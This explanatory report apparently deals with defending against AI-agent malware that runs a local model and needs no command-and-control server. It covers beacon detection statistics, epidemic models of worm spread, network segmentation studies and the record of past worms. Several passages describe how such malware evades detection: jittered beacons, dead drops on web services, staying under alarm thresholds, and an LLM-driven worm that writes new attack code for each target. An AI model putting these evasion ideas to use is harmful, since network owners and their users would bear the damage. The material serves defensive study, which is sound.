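# Defending against malicious AI agents that run locally without command and control

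## What command-and-control traffic is and how defenders use it

Command and control (C2) is the channel through which an attacker sends instructions to malicious software (malware) on a compromised computer and receives data from it. Most intruders use it to direct their malware by hand, looking at what the malware has found and deciding which command to send next. Security specialists call the person or group directing the intrusion its operator. The channel usually has to cross the boundary between the victim's network and the internet, so it leaves records in places the operator does not control. Much of network defence relies on those records.

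A language model could in principle take over the operator's role. When connected to tools that run commands and read files, the model becomes an agent that acts, observes the result and chooses its next step. An agent running on the victim's own computers might need no instructions from outside. How much defenders would lose in that case depends on how they use command-and-control traffic today.

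### An ordinary intrusion

In an invented but typical case, an employee of a mid-sized firm clicks on a malicious advertisement for a browser update and runs the file. The file is a downloader, a program that only fetches a larger one. It contacts a server on the internet and downloads a backdoor, which is software that gives someone else remote access to the machine. That download is already traffic between the victim and the attacker's infrastructure.

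The backdoor then begins to beacon, connecting to its control server at a set interval to collect any waiting instructions. Most beacons find none. *Network Security Modelling with Distributional Data* (2022), a study of how to identify control servers from traffic records, describes these contacts as short, routine signals that the infected device is available and listening. The infected machine starts the connection because firewalls usually block uninvited connections from outside but allow most outgoing ones.

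When the operator starts working on this machine, the traffic begins to carry commands in and their output out, such as the user's name, a list of neighbouring computers and saved passwords. The operator then uses an administrator's password to move to a file server, a step known as lateral movement. A sensor at the network boundary doesn't record this step because it happens inside the firm's network, but the commands directing it still arrive through the first machine. Finally, the operator gathers valuable files and sends them out, often through the same channel.

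MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists command and control and data theft as separate categories. *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) summarises the command-and-control techniques as encrypted channels, disguised traffic, backup channels for when the main one fails, and multi-stage channels. Encryption hides the commands but not the fact that two machines exchanged data, when they did so, or how much they exchanged. Data theft through the control channel can still stand out as an anomaly within one connection or across a series of them.

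In criminal intrusions, one group may gain the first foothold and pass it to another, which does the serious damage. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Google's incident-response firm during 2025, puts the median time to that hand-off at 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The time has fallen because the first group now often installs the second group's backdoor or tunnel during the initial infection. The second group's command-and-control channel may therefore be open from the first minute, when the defender's only alert concerns a minor piece of malware.

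### What the channel gives defenders

The most immediate benefit is finding infected machines. Once analysts know the address of one control server, they can search the whole organisation's logs for it and treat every computer that contacted it as possibly infected. In the invented firm, that search would find the employee's laptop and any other machine on which the operator had installed the same backdoor. It might miss the file server, which the operator reached from inside the network.

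The channel also lets defenders disable many infections at once. If ten thousand machines in forty countries take their instructions from one domain, authorities can seize or redirect that domain and cut the operator off from all of them on the same day, without having to visit each machine. The malware stays on the disks but receives no further instructions.

Defenders also use command-and-control traffic for attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack. Servers and domains take money and effort to set up, so attackers reuse them. If malware in a hospital and malware found months later in a bank contact the same server, investigators have reason to treat the two attacks as one campaign, and the hosting company's records may help identify a person behind it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because groups also rent and share infrastructure, and a single intrusion can involve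 two sets of servers if one group hands it off to another.

Defenders can get some of these benefits without the others. For example, a firm can block a control server in a country where no court order will reach it, and investigators can study a server that its owner abandoned years ago, even though there is nothing left to disable.

### How defenders find a beacon

Detection usually starts from flow records, which routers and similar devices produce as traffic passes through them. *Sharing Computer Network Logs for Security and Privacy* lists what such a record can hold: the addresses and ports at both ends, the protocol, the start and end times, the packet rate and the number of bytes. The records leave out the content of the communication, so they take little storage and remain useful when the traffic is encrypted.

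The analyst groups the records by pairs of addresses, one inside the network and one outside, and sorts each group by time. Subtracting each start time from the next gives a list of intervals, *d*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ. *Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* (2021) computes several features for each pair, including the average interval, the standard deviation of the intervals and the variation in the number of packets per flow. A low standard deviation in the intervals suggests periodic contact, but four seconds of deviation is small for a contact every minute and large for one every five seconds. Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the coefficient of variation, which lets the analyst compare fast and slow beacons.

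Suppose a backdoor contacts its server every 60 seconds, plus or minus a random amount of up to 10%, so that the intervals are uniformly distributed between 54 and 66 seconds. It makes 1,440 contacts a day on average. The standard deviation of a uniform distribution is its width divided by √12, which here is 12/√12, or about 3.46 seconds. Dividing that by the mean of 60 seconds gives a coefficient of variation of 0.058.

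If connections occurred at random moments, independently of one another, the standard deviation of the intervals between them would equal the average interval, giving a coefficient of 1. Human browsing tends to be even more irregular, because opening a page sets off a burst of connections within a second or two, followed by minutes of reading and hours of absence. The beacon in the example is at least seventeen times more regular than either, so its random variation does little to disguise it. In general, varying the interval uniformly by up to a fraction *j* either way yields a coefficient of *j*/√3, so even a variation of 50% yields only 0.29.

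Averages can mislead, however. If the employee closes the laptop for eight hours at night, the list holds about 959 intervals near 60 seconds and one of 28,800 seconds. That single gap raises the coefficient of variation from 0.06 to about 10, which makes the beacon look more irregular than human traffic. Because means and standard deviations may not separate malicious addresses from benign ones, *Network Security Modelling with Distributional Data* records quantiles, the values below which 5%, 10%, and so on up to 100% of the observations fall. In the laptop's case, the overnight gap would change only the last of these twenty values. The 5% quantile would stay near 54.6 seconds and the 95% quantile near 65.4.

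Regular contact with a server doesn't prove that a computer has malware, because legitimate software also runs on a schedule. Mail programs check for messages, computers synchronise their clocks and applications look for updates. Defenders therefore also check how rare the destination is. If 4,700 of a firm's 5,000 computers contact the same server every hour, it probably belongs to a software supplier. It is worth investigating when three computers contact a domain that no one in the firm had visited until a few days ago.

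An example with invented numbers shows why defenders need both tests. Suppose each of the 5,000 computers contacts 200 outside addresses a day, which makes a million pairs of computer and address to examine. If 1% of the pairs show regular contact, 10,000 remain, far too many for a team of analysts. If one in 200 of those involves a rare destination, 50 remain, few enough for one person to review.

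Reputation lists offer a quicker check. They contain addresses and domains that other organisations have already tied to attacks, and a match can justify a block within seconds. However, an address or domain is listed only after somebody has been attacked. Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting arm, argues in the summary *M-Trends 2026* that such fixed lists are no longer enough on their own, because attackers change their infrastructure quickly and use custom malware.

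Kutscher's recommended alternative, looking for departures from normal behaviour, is an old one. *Command & Control* (2014), a review of C2 techniques and defences, advised organisations to establish what traffic is normal for each device, network service and hour or day, and to look for deviations such as periodic beacons or surges in volume. Unusually large transfers may reveal data theft. The review also described two signs that appear in the records of the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. Some attackers move a domain rapidly from one address to another, and some malware generates new domain names by formula, uses each briefly and discards it. None of these methods requires prior knowledge of the malware or its servers.

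Detecting beacons by their timing requires a sensor in the right place and enough history. Confirming a slow beacon may take weeks of records, and many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. The method can't detect malware that makes no outside contact, because there are no intervals between connections to measure.

### From one server to none

A single control server is the simplest of several arrangements. Attackers can also use a peer-to-peer network, in which infected machines pass instructions among themselves. The operator can send a command to one machine and let it spread, so there is no central server to seize. However, this creates a lot of traffic between machines that would not normally communicate.

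Other attackers put their instructions in a file, message or account setting on a legitimate web service. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) cites Airstalk, malware that came to light in November 2025. It used the programming interfaces of a mobile device management system as a dead drop, where one side leaves a message for the other to collect. Rarity and reputation help defenders much less here because half the firm may use the same service, but the provider can close the account.

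On an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet, instructions and stolen files can travel on removable media such as USB drives. This is slow and depends on people carrying the drives back and forth. The most independent malware receives nothing after its release. It follows rules its author fixed in advance or, in the case this report covers, a model on the machine determines its next step.

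| Arrangement | How instructions reach the malware | What a sensor at the network boundary records | What defenders can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central server | Malware contacts one server or a few | Repeated contacts with the same destination | The server or its domain |
| Peer-to-peer network | Infected machines pass them on | Contacts with many other machines | Individual machines, but no centre |
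| Legitimate web service | Malware reads a file, message or account | Contacts with a well-known provider | The account |
| Removable media | People carry them on drives | Nothing | The drive, if someone finds it |
| None | They are in the program, or a model produces them on the spot | No control traffic, though attacks or theft may show | Nothing outside the infected machines |

Real malware mixes these methods. For example, a backdoor may use a central server by default and switch to a web service if the server disappears. Some backdoors do not beacon. In the J-Magic campaign of January 2025, which Verizon also lists, malware on Juniper routers monitored passing traffic for a special packet and opened a connection to the operator only when that packet arrived. The malware had an operator throughout, but it sent no periodic signal that could reveal the channel.

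### Three meanings of "no C2"

The phrase "no C2" can mislead, as J-Magic shows. People use it for at least three different claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Operator-free malware runs without a person directing it, but it can still generate a lot of network traffic. A worm, which is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a user's help, may scan much of the internet for new victims. Malware that consults a language model on a commercial provider's server may also have no operator, yet it has to send a query out of the network for each decision. Copies of operator-free malware may even exchange messages with one another.

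A lack of traffic leaving the network doesn't show whether an operator is controlling the malware. An operator can work across an air gap through USB drives. Even on a connected network, forty-nine of fifty infected machines may appear silent at the boundary because they take their commands from the fiftieth, the only one that contacts the outside server. Conversely, a worm with no operator and no outside contact would still have to search for other machines, log in to them and copy itself across. Sensors inside the network could record all of that, but an organisation may lack them, since many place their best sensors at the edge.

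"No network traffic at all" is the strongest claim and covers the fewest cases. It can be true of a program that encrypts or deletes the files on one computer, but not of one that spreads over a network. When someone says an AI worm needs no network communication, they can therefore only mean the first or second claim.

Which of these conditions an attacker can accept depends on the attacker's aim. Sabotage doesn't require sending anything back to the attacker, and a ransom note can appear on the victim's own screen. An espionage tool can work without an operator, but the data it collects eventually has to leave, either over the network or on a device that someone carries out.

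When malware queries a language model on a provider's server, the query crosses the network boundary, and the provider can log it and close the account. Local inference, which means running the model on the same machine as the malware, removes that connection. It requires an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download and run. No provider can withdraw a copy that someone already has.

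The obvious obstacle to running a model locally is its size. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 gigabytes. Quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits, reduces this to about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, usually with some loss of quality. Running the model requires additional memory and is slow without a suitable graphics processor. An attacker who avoids connecting to a provider must therefore either install a large file and put a heavy load on the victim's hardware, or find a model that is already there. One well-equipped machine could also run the model for others on the network, but their queries would then create internal network traffic.

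### How intrusions come to light

Losing control traffic as a signal would be a very serious loss if most intrusions were discovered through it. The two best-known annual surveys provide only partial evidence on whether they are. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, organisations discovered the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before. An outside party told them in 34%, and the attacker did in 14%. In ransomware cases, where attackers have to announce themselves to extort the victim, the attackers gave notice in 44% of cases, victims discovered the intrusion themselves in 41%, and outsiders alerted them in 15%.

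These figures show who noticed an intrusion but not what they noticed. An internal discovery may begin with a beacon, an alert from endpoint detection (software on each machine that records and assesses how its programs behave), or an administrator who sees a login at 3 a.m. An outside warning may come from police who hold a seized control server, or from a customer whose data has turned up for sale. Only the attackers' own announcements clearly don't depend on detecting C2, and they usually come after the damage is done.

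Intruders in Mandiant's cases spent a median of 14 days in a network before discovery, up from 11 the year before. The time varied widely by type of intrusion. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who had obtained jobs under false identities. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers place on network appliances where endpoint detection does not run, lasted 393 days on average. An operator with a working control channel can therefore go undetected for more than a year, so defenders cannot count on the channel to reveal an intrusion.

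ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports IBM's latest finding that organisations took a mean of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. This is consistent with the much shorter median of 14 days because IBM's figure includes containment time, a few very long cases raise a mean far more than a median, and the two firms study different sets of victims.

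Backdoors, which use C2, made up 36% of the malware families Mandiant observed in 2025, by far the largest share of any type. Each family counts once in that figure, whether it appeared in one intrusion or hundreds. Beacon, the remote-control component of the commercial attack-simulation toolkit Cobalt Strike, fell to fourth among the most frequently observed families after five years in first place.

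Verizon instead counts breaches, with more than 22,000 between November 2024 and October 2025 from almost a hundred contributing organisations. A backdoor or C2 function appeared in 16%, up from 14%. The report gives no figures for how victims discovered the breaches or how long these lasted. The 16% is probably too low, because contributors could not classify some of the hacking and malware they knew had occurred, and these cases form the second-largest category of actions. The data also covers only successful attacks that someone noticed and a contributor had details of, so malware that worked alone and unnoticed would not be counted.

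The other 84% could still have had an operator. Among the more complex breaches, which Verizon groups as "System Intrusion", the use of backdoors and C2 fell by 27% in a year, while the use of legitimate software for managing computers remotely grew by 240%. Verizon attributes the change to defenders getting better at catching traditional tools such as Cobalt Strike, which has led attackers to come in by the routes that employees use. An attacker who logs in through a firm's own remote-access service with a stolen password may never need a backdoor, but still steers the intrusion by hand.

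## What mathematical models say about containing spread without a control server

When a worm has no control server, defenders have to stop it on the infected machines or on the connections between them. Their success depends largely on how fast they work compared with how fast the worm spreads. Researchers compare the two speeds using equations from epidemiology.

### The basic equation

Suppose a network contains *N* machines that a worm is able to infect, and *I* of them have it at time *t*. Each infected machine would infect β others per day if all its targets were still clean. As the worm spreads, more of its attempts land on machines that already have it, so only the fraction 1 − *I*/*N* leads to new infections. Meanwhile, defenders clean machines at a rate γ, which means that an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. Subtracting the cleaned machines from the newly infected ones gives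 the change in *I* per day:

*dI*/*dt* = β*I*(1 − *I*/*N*) − γ*I*

At the start, *I* is tiny compared with *N*, so the term in brackets is close to 1 and the equation reduces to *dI*/*dt* = (β − γ)*I*. The ratio β/γ, which epidemiologists call the basic reproduction number, is the number of machines that one infected machine infects before somebody cleans it. The number of infected machines initially grows exponentially if this ratio is above 1 and shrinks exponentially if it is below 1. In this model, a machine counts as clean once it can no longer infect others, so disconnecting it is enough for as long as it stays disconnected.

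The equation assumes that a cleaned machine is as vulnerable as it was before. If β is larger than γ, the infection never dies out, but settles where the two terms balance, at *I* = *N*(1 − γ/β). With 1,000 machines, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.25 per day, 500 machines end up infected, and every day defenders clean 125 machines while the worm infects another 125. If defenders also fixed the vulnerability on each machine they cleaned, the same worm would still infect about 80% of the network over time, but would then die out for lack of targets.

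Patching is less effective against a worm that has many ways in. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a laboratory worm, built at the University of Toronto, that works out a separate attack for each target. They point out that patching one flaw blocks only one of the worm's paths. *AgentWorm* (2026) applies the equation with reinfection to a worm that spreads among AI agents. If operators reset 5% of the infected agents per cycle, the infected share levels off at about 95%, even for agents using the most resistant model.

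Reinfection is worse without a control server because defenders cannot cut off every copy at once. They have to go from machine to machine while the remaining copies keep attacking. Fred Cohen, who gave the first formal account of computer viruses, called this "infinite tail chasing". In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), he wrote that removal on a running system would probably fail unless the cure spread faster than the virus. He suggested instead isolating one group of users at a time and cleaning their files while everyone else kept working.

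### How long responders have

An outbreak's early doubling time, *T* = ln 2/(β − γ), gives a rough deadline for cleaning infected machines. If nobody is cleaning machines yet, γ = 0 and β = ln 2/*T*. The outbreak shrinks only once the average infection lasts less than 1/β = *T*/ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times. If some cleaning was already under way when *T* was measured, β is higher and the deadline is shorter.

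*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that Slammer, a worm released in January 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. That gives an infection rate of β = 0.0815 per second, so to contain it, defenders would have had to clean or isolate the average infected machine within about 12 seconds, which no human team can do. Many sites began filtering the worm's traffic within an hour, but *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same group, reports that Slammer had infected almost all vulnerable machines long before the first filters went up.

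A much slower worm might double every two days, which gives a β of 0.35 per day. Containing it requires cleaning infected machines within about 2.9 days on average, which people can barely manage. If the worm infects a machine at 6 p.m. on Friday and staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, they have about six hours left to clean it within that average.

Because the deadline applies to the average, a few machines that stay infected for weeks can keep an outbreak growing even if defenders clean the rest quickly. Suppose defenders clean 90 of every 100 infected machines after one day but take 30 days to find and clean the other ten. The average is 3.9 days, and the outbreak keeps growing. If they clean those ten after 15 days, the average falls to 2.4 days and the outbreak shrinks. Mandiant's median of 14 days before discovery covers whole intrusions, most of which were not worms, but it suggests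 that many organisations would miss even the slower deadline.

### Blocking the worm's connections

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues considered cleaning too slow to matter during an outbreak. After Code Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 web servers in 2001, it took 16 days for most owners to fix the flaw. The researchers therefore dropped the cleaning rate, γ, from the model and simulated defences that block the worm's traffic.

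Their simulated worm could infect 360,000 machines among the internet's 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible addresses. Each infected machine tried ten random addresses per second, so β was 10 × 360,000/2³², or about one new infection per infected machine every 20 minutes. The researchers ran each scenario at least 100 times and measured how many machines were infected after 24 hours. They reported the 95th percentile instead of the average because a few lucky hits early on make a big difference. After four hours without any defence, the average outbreak had reached 55% of vulnerable machines, but the 95th percentile was 80%.

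The study compared two defences. With address blocking, everyone ignores traffic from machines on a list of infected addresses. With content filtering, everyone discards traffic that contains a signature, a pattern found in the worm. In the ideal case, where the whole internet took part and received every update at once, address blocking kept infections below 1% only if each new address went out within 20 minutes. A machine blocked within that time infects fewer than one other on average, which is the same threshold as before. Content filtering achieved the same result with a delay of up to two hours, because a single signature stops every copy of the worm.

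Faster worms left much less time to respond. At 100 attempts per second, defenders had to react within three minutes with address blocking, or 18 minutes with content filtering, to hold the worm to 10% of machines. At 1,000 attempts per second, even content filtering had to start within two minutes.

The results were worse when only some networks took part. With content filtering after two hours, the original worm reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines when 75% of customer networks filtered at their borders. Filtering by the 40 best-connected internet providers kept it below 5%, because most traffic between other networks passes through them. But against a worm making 100 attempts per second, even the top 100 providers could not hold infections below 18%, no matter how quickly they reacted, because the worm could spread through the few paths that bypassed them.

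None of these defences relies on disrupting a control server, so malware can't evade them just by operating without one. A worm that changes its own code or attacks is a bigger problem. Moore and colleagues note that if every copy needed its own signature, content filtering would be no better than address blocking. For Code Red, the time available to respond would fall from two hours to 20 minutes. A worm driven by a language model may be nearly as hard to filter if it writes new attack code for each target, unless its copies share some other feature that a filter can recognise.

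### Dividing the network

The basic equation assumes that every machine can reach every other, which is rarely true inside a company. Draief and Massoulie show in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* that an outbreak that starts on a few machines stays small when the cleaning rate divided by the infection rate per connection exceeds the network's spectral radius. The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which machines connect to which, and it rises with the number of connections and the presence of busy hubs. For 1,000 machines that can all reach one another, it is 999. Splitting them into 20 isolated segments of 50 lowers it to 49, so defenders could take about twenty times as long to clean each machine and still contain an outbreak.

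Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Network Resilience against Self-Propagating Malware Attacks*, tested containment measures on records of real connections inside a large retail company. They mapped the connections separately for each of six network ports, the numbered channels that different services use, and simulated a worm with rates estimated from laboratory runs of WannaCry, the ransomware worm of 2017. On one map, with about 61,000 machines, the worm infected 97% without any defenses. Securing the 50 best-connected machines cut that to 1%. Securing machines at random did little, because most have few connections. On another map, splitting up the busiest hubs and isolating groups of closely connected machines limited infections to 11%.

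The 1% figure is probably too optimistic for a worm that can attack several services. Such a worm could use the connections on all six maps together, and the 50 best-connected machines on one map may not be hubs on another. The maps also show only connections that machines had used, and a worm could use any others that the company's firewalls allow.

Another approach is to confine a worm to the part of the network where it starts. *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms* (Weaver, Staniford and Paxson, 2004) describes methods, suitable for cheap network hardware, that stop an infected machine before it has tried ten addresses. If one address in 50 belongs to a vulnerable machine, ten random attempts produce 0.2 new infections on average and the outbreak dies out, but they could produce ten if every address belongs to a vulnerable machine.

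Combining several ways of finding victims can also make a worm far more dangerous. *Hybrid Epidemics* (Zhang, Zhou and Chain, 2014) studied the first day of Conficker, a 2008 worm that tried random internet addresses, machines in the same local network and machines in ten neighbouring networks. Random searching took more than ten million attempts per infection, while local searching often succeeded but could not reach other networks. In simulations, neither method caused an outbreak alone, and searching only neighbouring networks caused a large but very slow one. A mixture of random and local searching spread the worm widely and fast.

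An infected machine stayed active for 156 minutes on average, and shortening this to 120 minutes barely changed the predicted size of the outbreak. That fits the basic equation, since a 23% cut doesn't help much if the reproduction number stays well above 1. The 156 minutes is an estimate because the researchers counted a machine as recovered when its attempts stopped, even if someone had just switched it off.

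### How well the curve fits a worm that reasons

A model of exponential growth that levels off fits some worms well and other malware less well. *Inside the Slammer Worm* shows a close match for Slammer until the worm's own traffic overloaded the networks. *Computers and epidemiology* (Kephart, White and Chess, 1993) found that even the successful viruses of its time spread far more slowly than the exponential rate some people had claimed. It also found that central reporting and response within an organisation was an extremely effective defence.

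The simple equations also failed to match WannaCry closely. In *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (2022), Chernikova's group analysed 15 laboratory runs and found that infected machines paused for irregular periods between attacks. Adding a dormant state improved the fit in all but one run. In this model, dormancy slows an outbreak but doesn't change whether it takes off, because a machine that wakes up resumes its attacks. For responders, this means a quiet machine may still be infected.

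The Toronto worm departs further from the usual curve. Guan and colleagues report that its growth was linear at first and then slowed, and that it took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network. It spread slowly because each target required hundreds of queries to the language model. Fitting the usual curve to those five days gives a doubling time of one day, so a similar worm would reach half of a 33,000-machine network in 15 days. If it instead kept adding about three machines a day, it would take 15 years. Neither forecast is very reliable, because 33 machines allow only five doublings and the published curve is an average of 15 runs.

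The worm's straight-line growth may be a result of the laboratory set-up, in which all copies sent their queries to a shared pool of graphics processors, so infecting another machine added no computing power. If a worm can infect only a fixed number of machines per day, *c*, its early growth follows *dI*/*dt* = *c* − γ*I*, where *I* is the number of infected machines and γ is the cleaning rate. This equation has no threshold cleaning rate above which the worm dies out. Instead, the number of infected machines levels off at *c*/γ, which is about nine for three new infections a day and an average cleaning time of 2.9 days. In that case, defenders could do the most good by finding the machines that run the model.

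Outside the laboratory, a worm that captured more graphics processors could speed up, and its growth might become exponential. But an attacker who began with a single processor could face a bottleneck that the shared pool avoided. The test network made spreading easy, since every machine had a planted weakness and could reach all the others. Dividing such a network might not slow a worm that spends most of its time reasoning, but it would limit how many machines the worm could reach.

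### Why perfect detection is impossible

Every cleaning rate above depends on finding the infected machines, and Cohen proved that no program can do this perfectly. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Suppose a detector, D, could correctly classify every program as a virus or not. Someone could then write a program that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D returns "not a virus". D would be wrong either way, because the program spreads if D returns "not a virus" and does nothing if D returns "virus". No detector can therefore be right about every program, and computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

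A similar argument shows that no program can always tell whether two pieces of code are equivalent versions of the same virus. Watching what programs do doesn't remove the difficulty, because a compiler that produces a new version of itself fits the definition of a virus even when it is working as intended. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) presents Cohen's proof and a later proof that there are viruses that no error-free detector can catch.

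These results rule out a detector that classifies every possible program correctly. Cohen noted that a suitable detector can still find any given virus, although a suitable virus can also evade any given detector. He suggested accepting some false alarms and misses to catch most viruses. An outbreak can shrink despite such errors because the growth condition depends on the average time to cleaning. In the example of the two-day worm, the outbreak shrank even though defenders missed one machine in ten for 15 days.

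Cohen also proposed raising an alarm when a program performs unusual actions too often. An attacker who knew the limit could write a virus that stayed below it, but that virus would have to spread more slowly, which would lower β and give defenders more time.

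## What past worms that ran without an operator did and what stopped them

The Morris worm of 1988, Code Red in 2001, Slammer in 2003, and WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017 all found and infected new machines without outside instructions, so defenders could not stop them from spreading by cutting a control channel. Some of the attackers had other reasons to deal with victims, such as the ransom WannaCry demanded.

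### How they spread

The Morris worm appeared on the evening of 2 November 1988, when the internet connected about 60,000 computers. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes how the worm exploited flaws in two common network programs, guessed passwords, and used "trusted" logins, which let users of one machine into another without a password. Because many people had the same password on several machines, one correct guess could open all of them. Some sites reported that the worm had quickly broken more than half of their passwords. Within seven hours of the first known infection, it had reached universities from Massachusetts to California.

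Code Red spread through a single flaw in Microsoft's web server software. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) reconstructs its spread from traffic records. The first version, released on 12 July 2001, spread slowly because every copy tried the same list of addresses. A week later, a second version that chose addresses at random infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. The number of active infections rose around 8 a.m. local time and fell as people went home, so many of the machines were probably office desktops whose users didn't know they were running a web server.

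Slammer was much faster because it could infect a machine with a single small packet and didn't wait for a reply. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm*, it infected at least 75,000 machines and reached over 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. After about three minutes, its copies were sending a total of 55 million probes per second, and limited bandwidth slowed its growth from then on.

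WannaCry and NotPetya used the same exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces it to the US National Security Agency. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April 2017, and both worms were using it within about two months. WannaCry spread both within and between networks and infected more than 230,000 machines within eight hours. NotPetya used the exploit only within networks. The estimate of 664,000 NotPetya infections is weak because it scales up one anonymous expert's figure for Ukraine, which he based on the cases he had seen.

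| Worm | Machines infected | Patch available before the worm | What people noticed | What stopped or limited it | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988) | 1,000–3,000, or 6,000 | None | Overloaded machines | Patches and disconnection, over two days | $100,000 to $10 million |
| Code Red (2001) | 359,000 in under 14 hours | 23 days | Probes, defaced web pages | A stop date in its own code, then patching | $2.6 billion (doubtful) |
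| Slammer (2003) | At least 75,000, most within 10 minutes | About six months | Network outages | Few machines left to infect; filters cut its traffic | No reliable estimate |
| WannaCry (2017) | Over 230,000 in 8 hours | About two months | Encrypted files, ransom notes | A domain check in its own code | $1–4 billion |
| NotPetya (2017) | About 664,000 (weak estimate) | About three months | Wiped disks, false ransom notes | Its exploit worked only inside networks | $3–10 billion |

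### What gave them away

At 10:04 p.m. on the first evening, the Morris worm entered a machine that linked the University of California, Berkeley, to the wider internet. Two staff members found it soon after because the machine was unusually busy. The worm was supposed to limit the number of copies on each machine, but one copy in seven ignored the limit, and the copies piled up. At the University of Utah, the average number of programs waiting to run on a similar machine reached 100, when it was normally below ten, and Princeton's main computer crashed.

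The load showed that something was wrong but didn't identify the cause. The next morning, Spafford, at Purdue University, found his machines so overloaded that he couldn't read his mail, which included a warning about the worm. He mistook the problem for a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart.

GAO (1989), the US Congress's audit office, concluded that the worm's traffic looked the same as legitimate traffic until the worm infected a computer, so the network gave no earlier warning. The worm contained code to send a short signal to a machine at Berkeley after roughly every fifteenth infection, which might have served as a crude beacon, but a programming error stopped it from ever sending the signal.

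Researchers discovered Code Red through its search for victims. On 13 July, the day after its release, the security firm eEye received logs of its attacks. When the faster version appeared, Moore and colleagues saw a sudden rise in probes to their network telescope, a large block of addresses with no computers behind them. Almost no legitimate traffic goes to such a block, so a worm that tries random addresses soon stands out.

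Slammer carried no destructive code, but its traffic caused flight cancellations, cash machine failures and problems with data terminals at an emergency call centre near Seattle. WannaCry and NotPetya revealed their presence by displaying messages on victims' screens. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) into WannaCry's effects on the National Health Service (NHS) in England, the first hospital trusts reported problems late in the morning of Friday 12 May, the national emergency team heard about them at 1:06 p.m., and NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m. Staff had been phoning whichever organisations they could think of, including the police.

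Nobody discovered any of the five worms by spotting a beacon. This is encouraging for defenders who expect to have no beacons to detect, but the record would not include a worm that disturbed nothing.

CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that attacked the same web server flaw in August 2001, shows how much detection can depend on the way a worm spreads. It waited a day before spreading, then sent only one probe in eight to a random address and the rest to nearby networks. The network telescope that had detected Code Red recorded no change, partly because the two worms infected the same kinds of machine. Moore and colleagues could not tell the worms' probes apart without examining packet contents. The one-day delay also meant that an administrator who checked connection logs from around the time symptoms began would find nothing unusual.

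### How the outbreaks ended

Volunteers at universities did most of the work against the Morris worm. Berkeley's programmers sent out a patch for the mail program before 6 a.m. on the first morning. That afternoon, staff at Purdue found that the worm was reinfecting patched machines by another route. Researchers at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than 12 hours that the patch wasn't enough, but had not publicised it. New patches for both software flaws went out in the evening, but they were corrupted on the way and didn't reach many sites until the next day. By Friday evening, two days after the outbreak began, most sites were clear of the worm.

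The responders were also trying to coordinate over the network the worm was clogging. At 3:34 a.m. on the first night, a friend of the worm's author anonymously posted three brief instructions for stopping it, but the message took well over 24 hours to get through. Many sites disconnected to protect themselves, which cut them off from the fixes. The NHS had the same problem 29 years later with WannaCry, which disrupted 46 trusts it had not infected, in part because they had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution. National bodies then had trouble reaching them, and staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones.

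Code Red stopped spreading at midnight on 19 July because its author had programmed it to flood the White House website with traffic instead from the 20th to the 28th of each month. The site's webmaster foiled that attack by changing the server's IP address, as SpaceDaily reported. The worm then went dormant, but it was widely expected to resume on 1 August.

Owners were slow to patch their machines during the pause, despite a well-publicised deadline. Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the originally infected machines each day and found that the patched share rose by only about 1.5% a day in late July. The worm returned on 1 August and infected about 275,000 machines by midnight. The patched share climbed from 32% to 64% only after this, so the new outbreak persuaded more owners to patch than the deadline had. The second outbreak was smaller than the first, probably because of the earlier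 patching.

The filters against Slammer came too late to prevent infections, but they were easy to apply because the worm used a port that carried little important traffic. *Inside the Slammer Worm* points out that if the worm had used the port for web traffic, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm did.

NotPetya's reach depended mostly on its design. Halstead and Righetti say it was built to confine the damage to Ukraine, where about three-quarters of the infections occurred, although it also severely damaged companies elsewhere. They say it didn't spread further because it used its exploit only within networks, not between them, and they don't credit defenders with limiting it.

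### The WannaCry kill switch

On the day WannaCry appeared, Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who writes as MalwareTech, found a forum for sharing threat information full of posts about NHS sites. He got a copy of the malware from a fellow researcher and ran it on an isolated test system. The malware tried to contact an unregistered domain, which Hutchins registered at once (MalwareTech, *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, 2017).

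His job included finding unregistered domains that malware used to reach its control servers, and he had registered several thousand in the past year. He pointed each one at a sinkhole, a server that defenders run to receive traffic from infected machines that would otherwise go to the attacker. The sinkhole showed how many machines were infected and where, so that he could have their owners warned. He didn't yet know what the new domain was for, but he assumed it would be useful in the same way.

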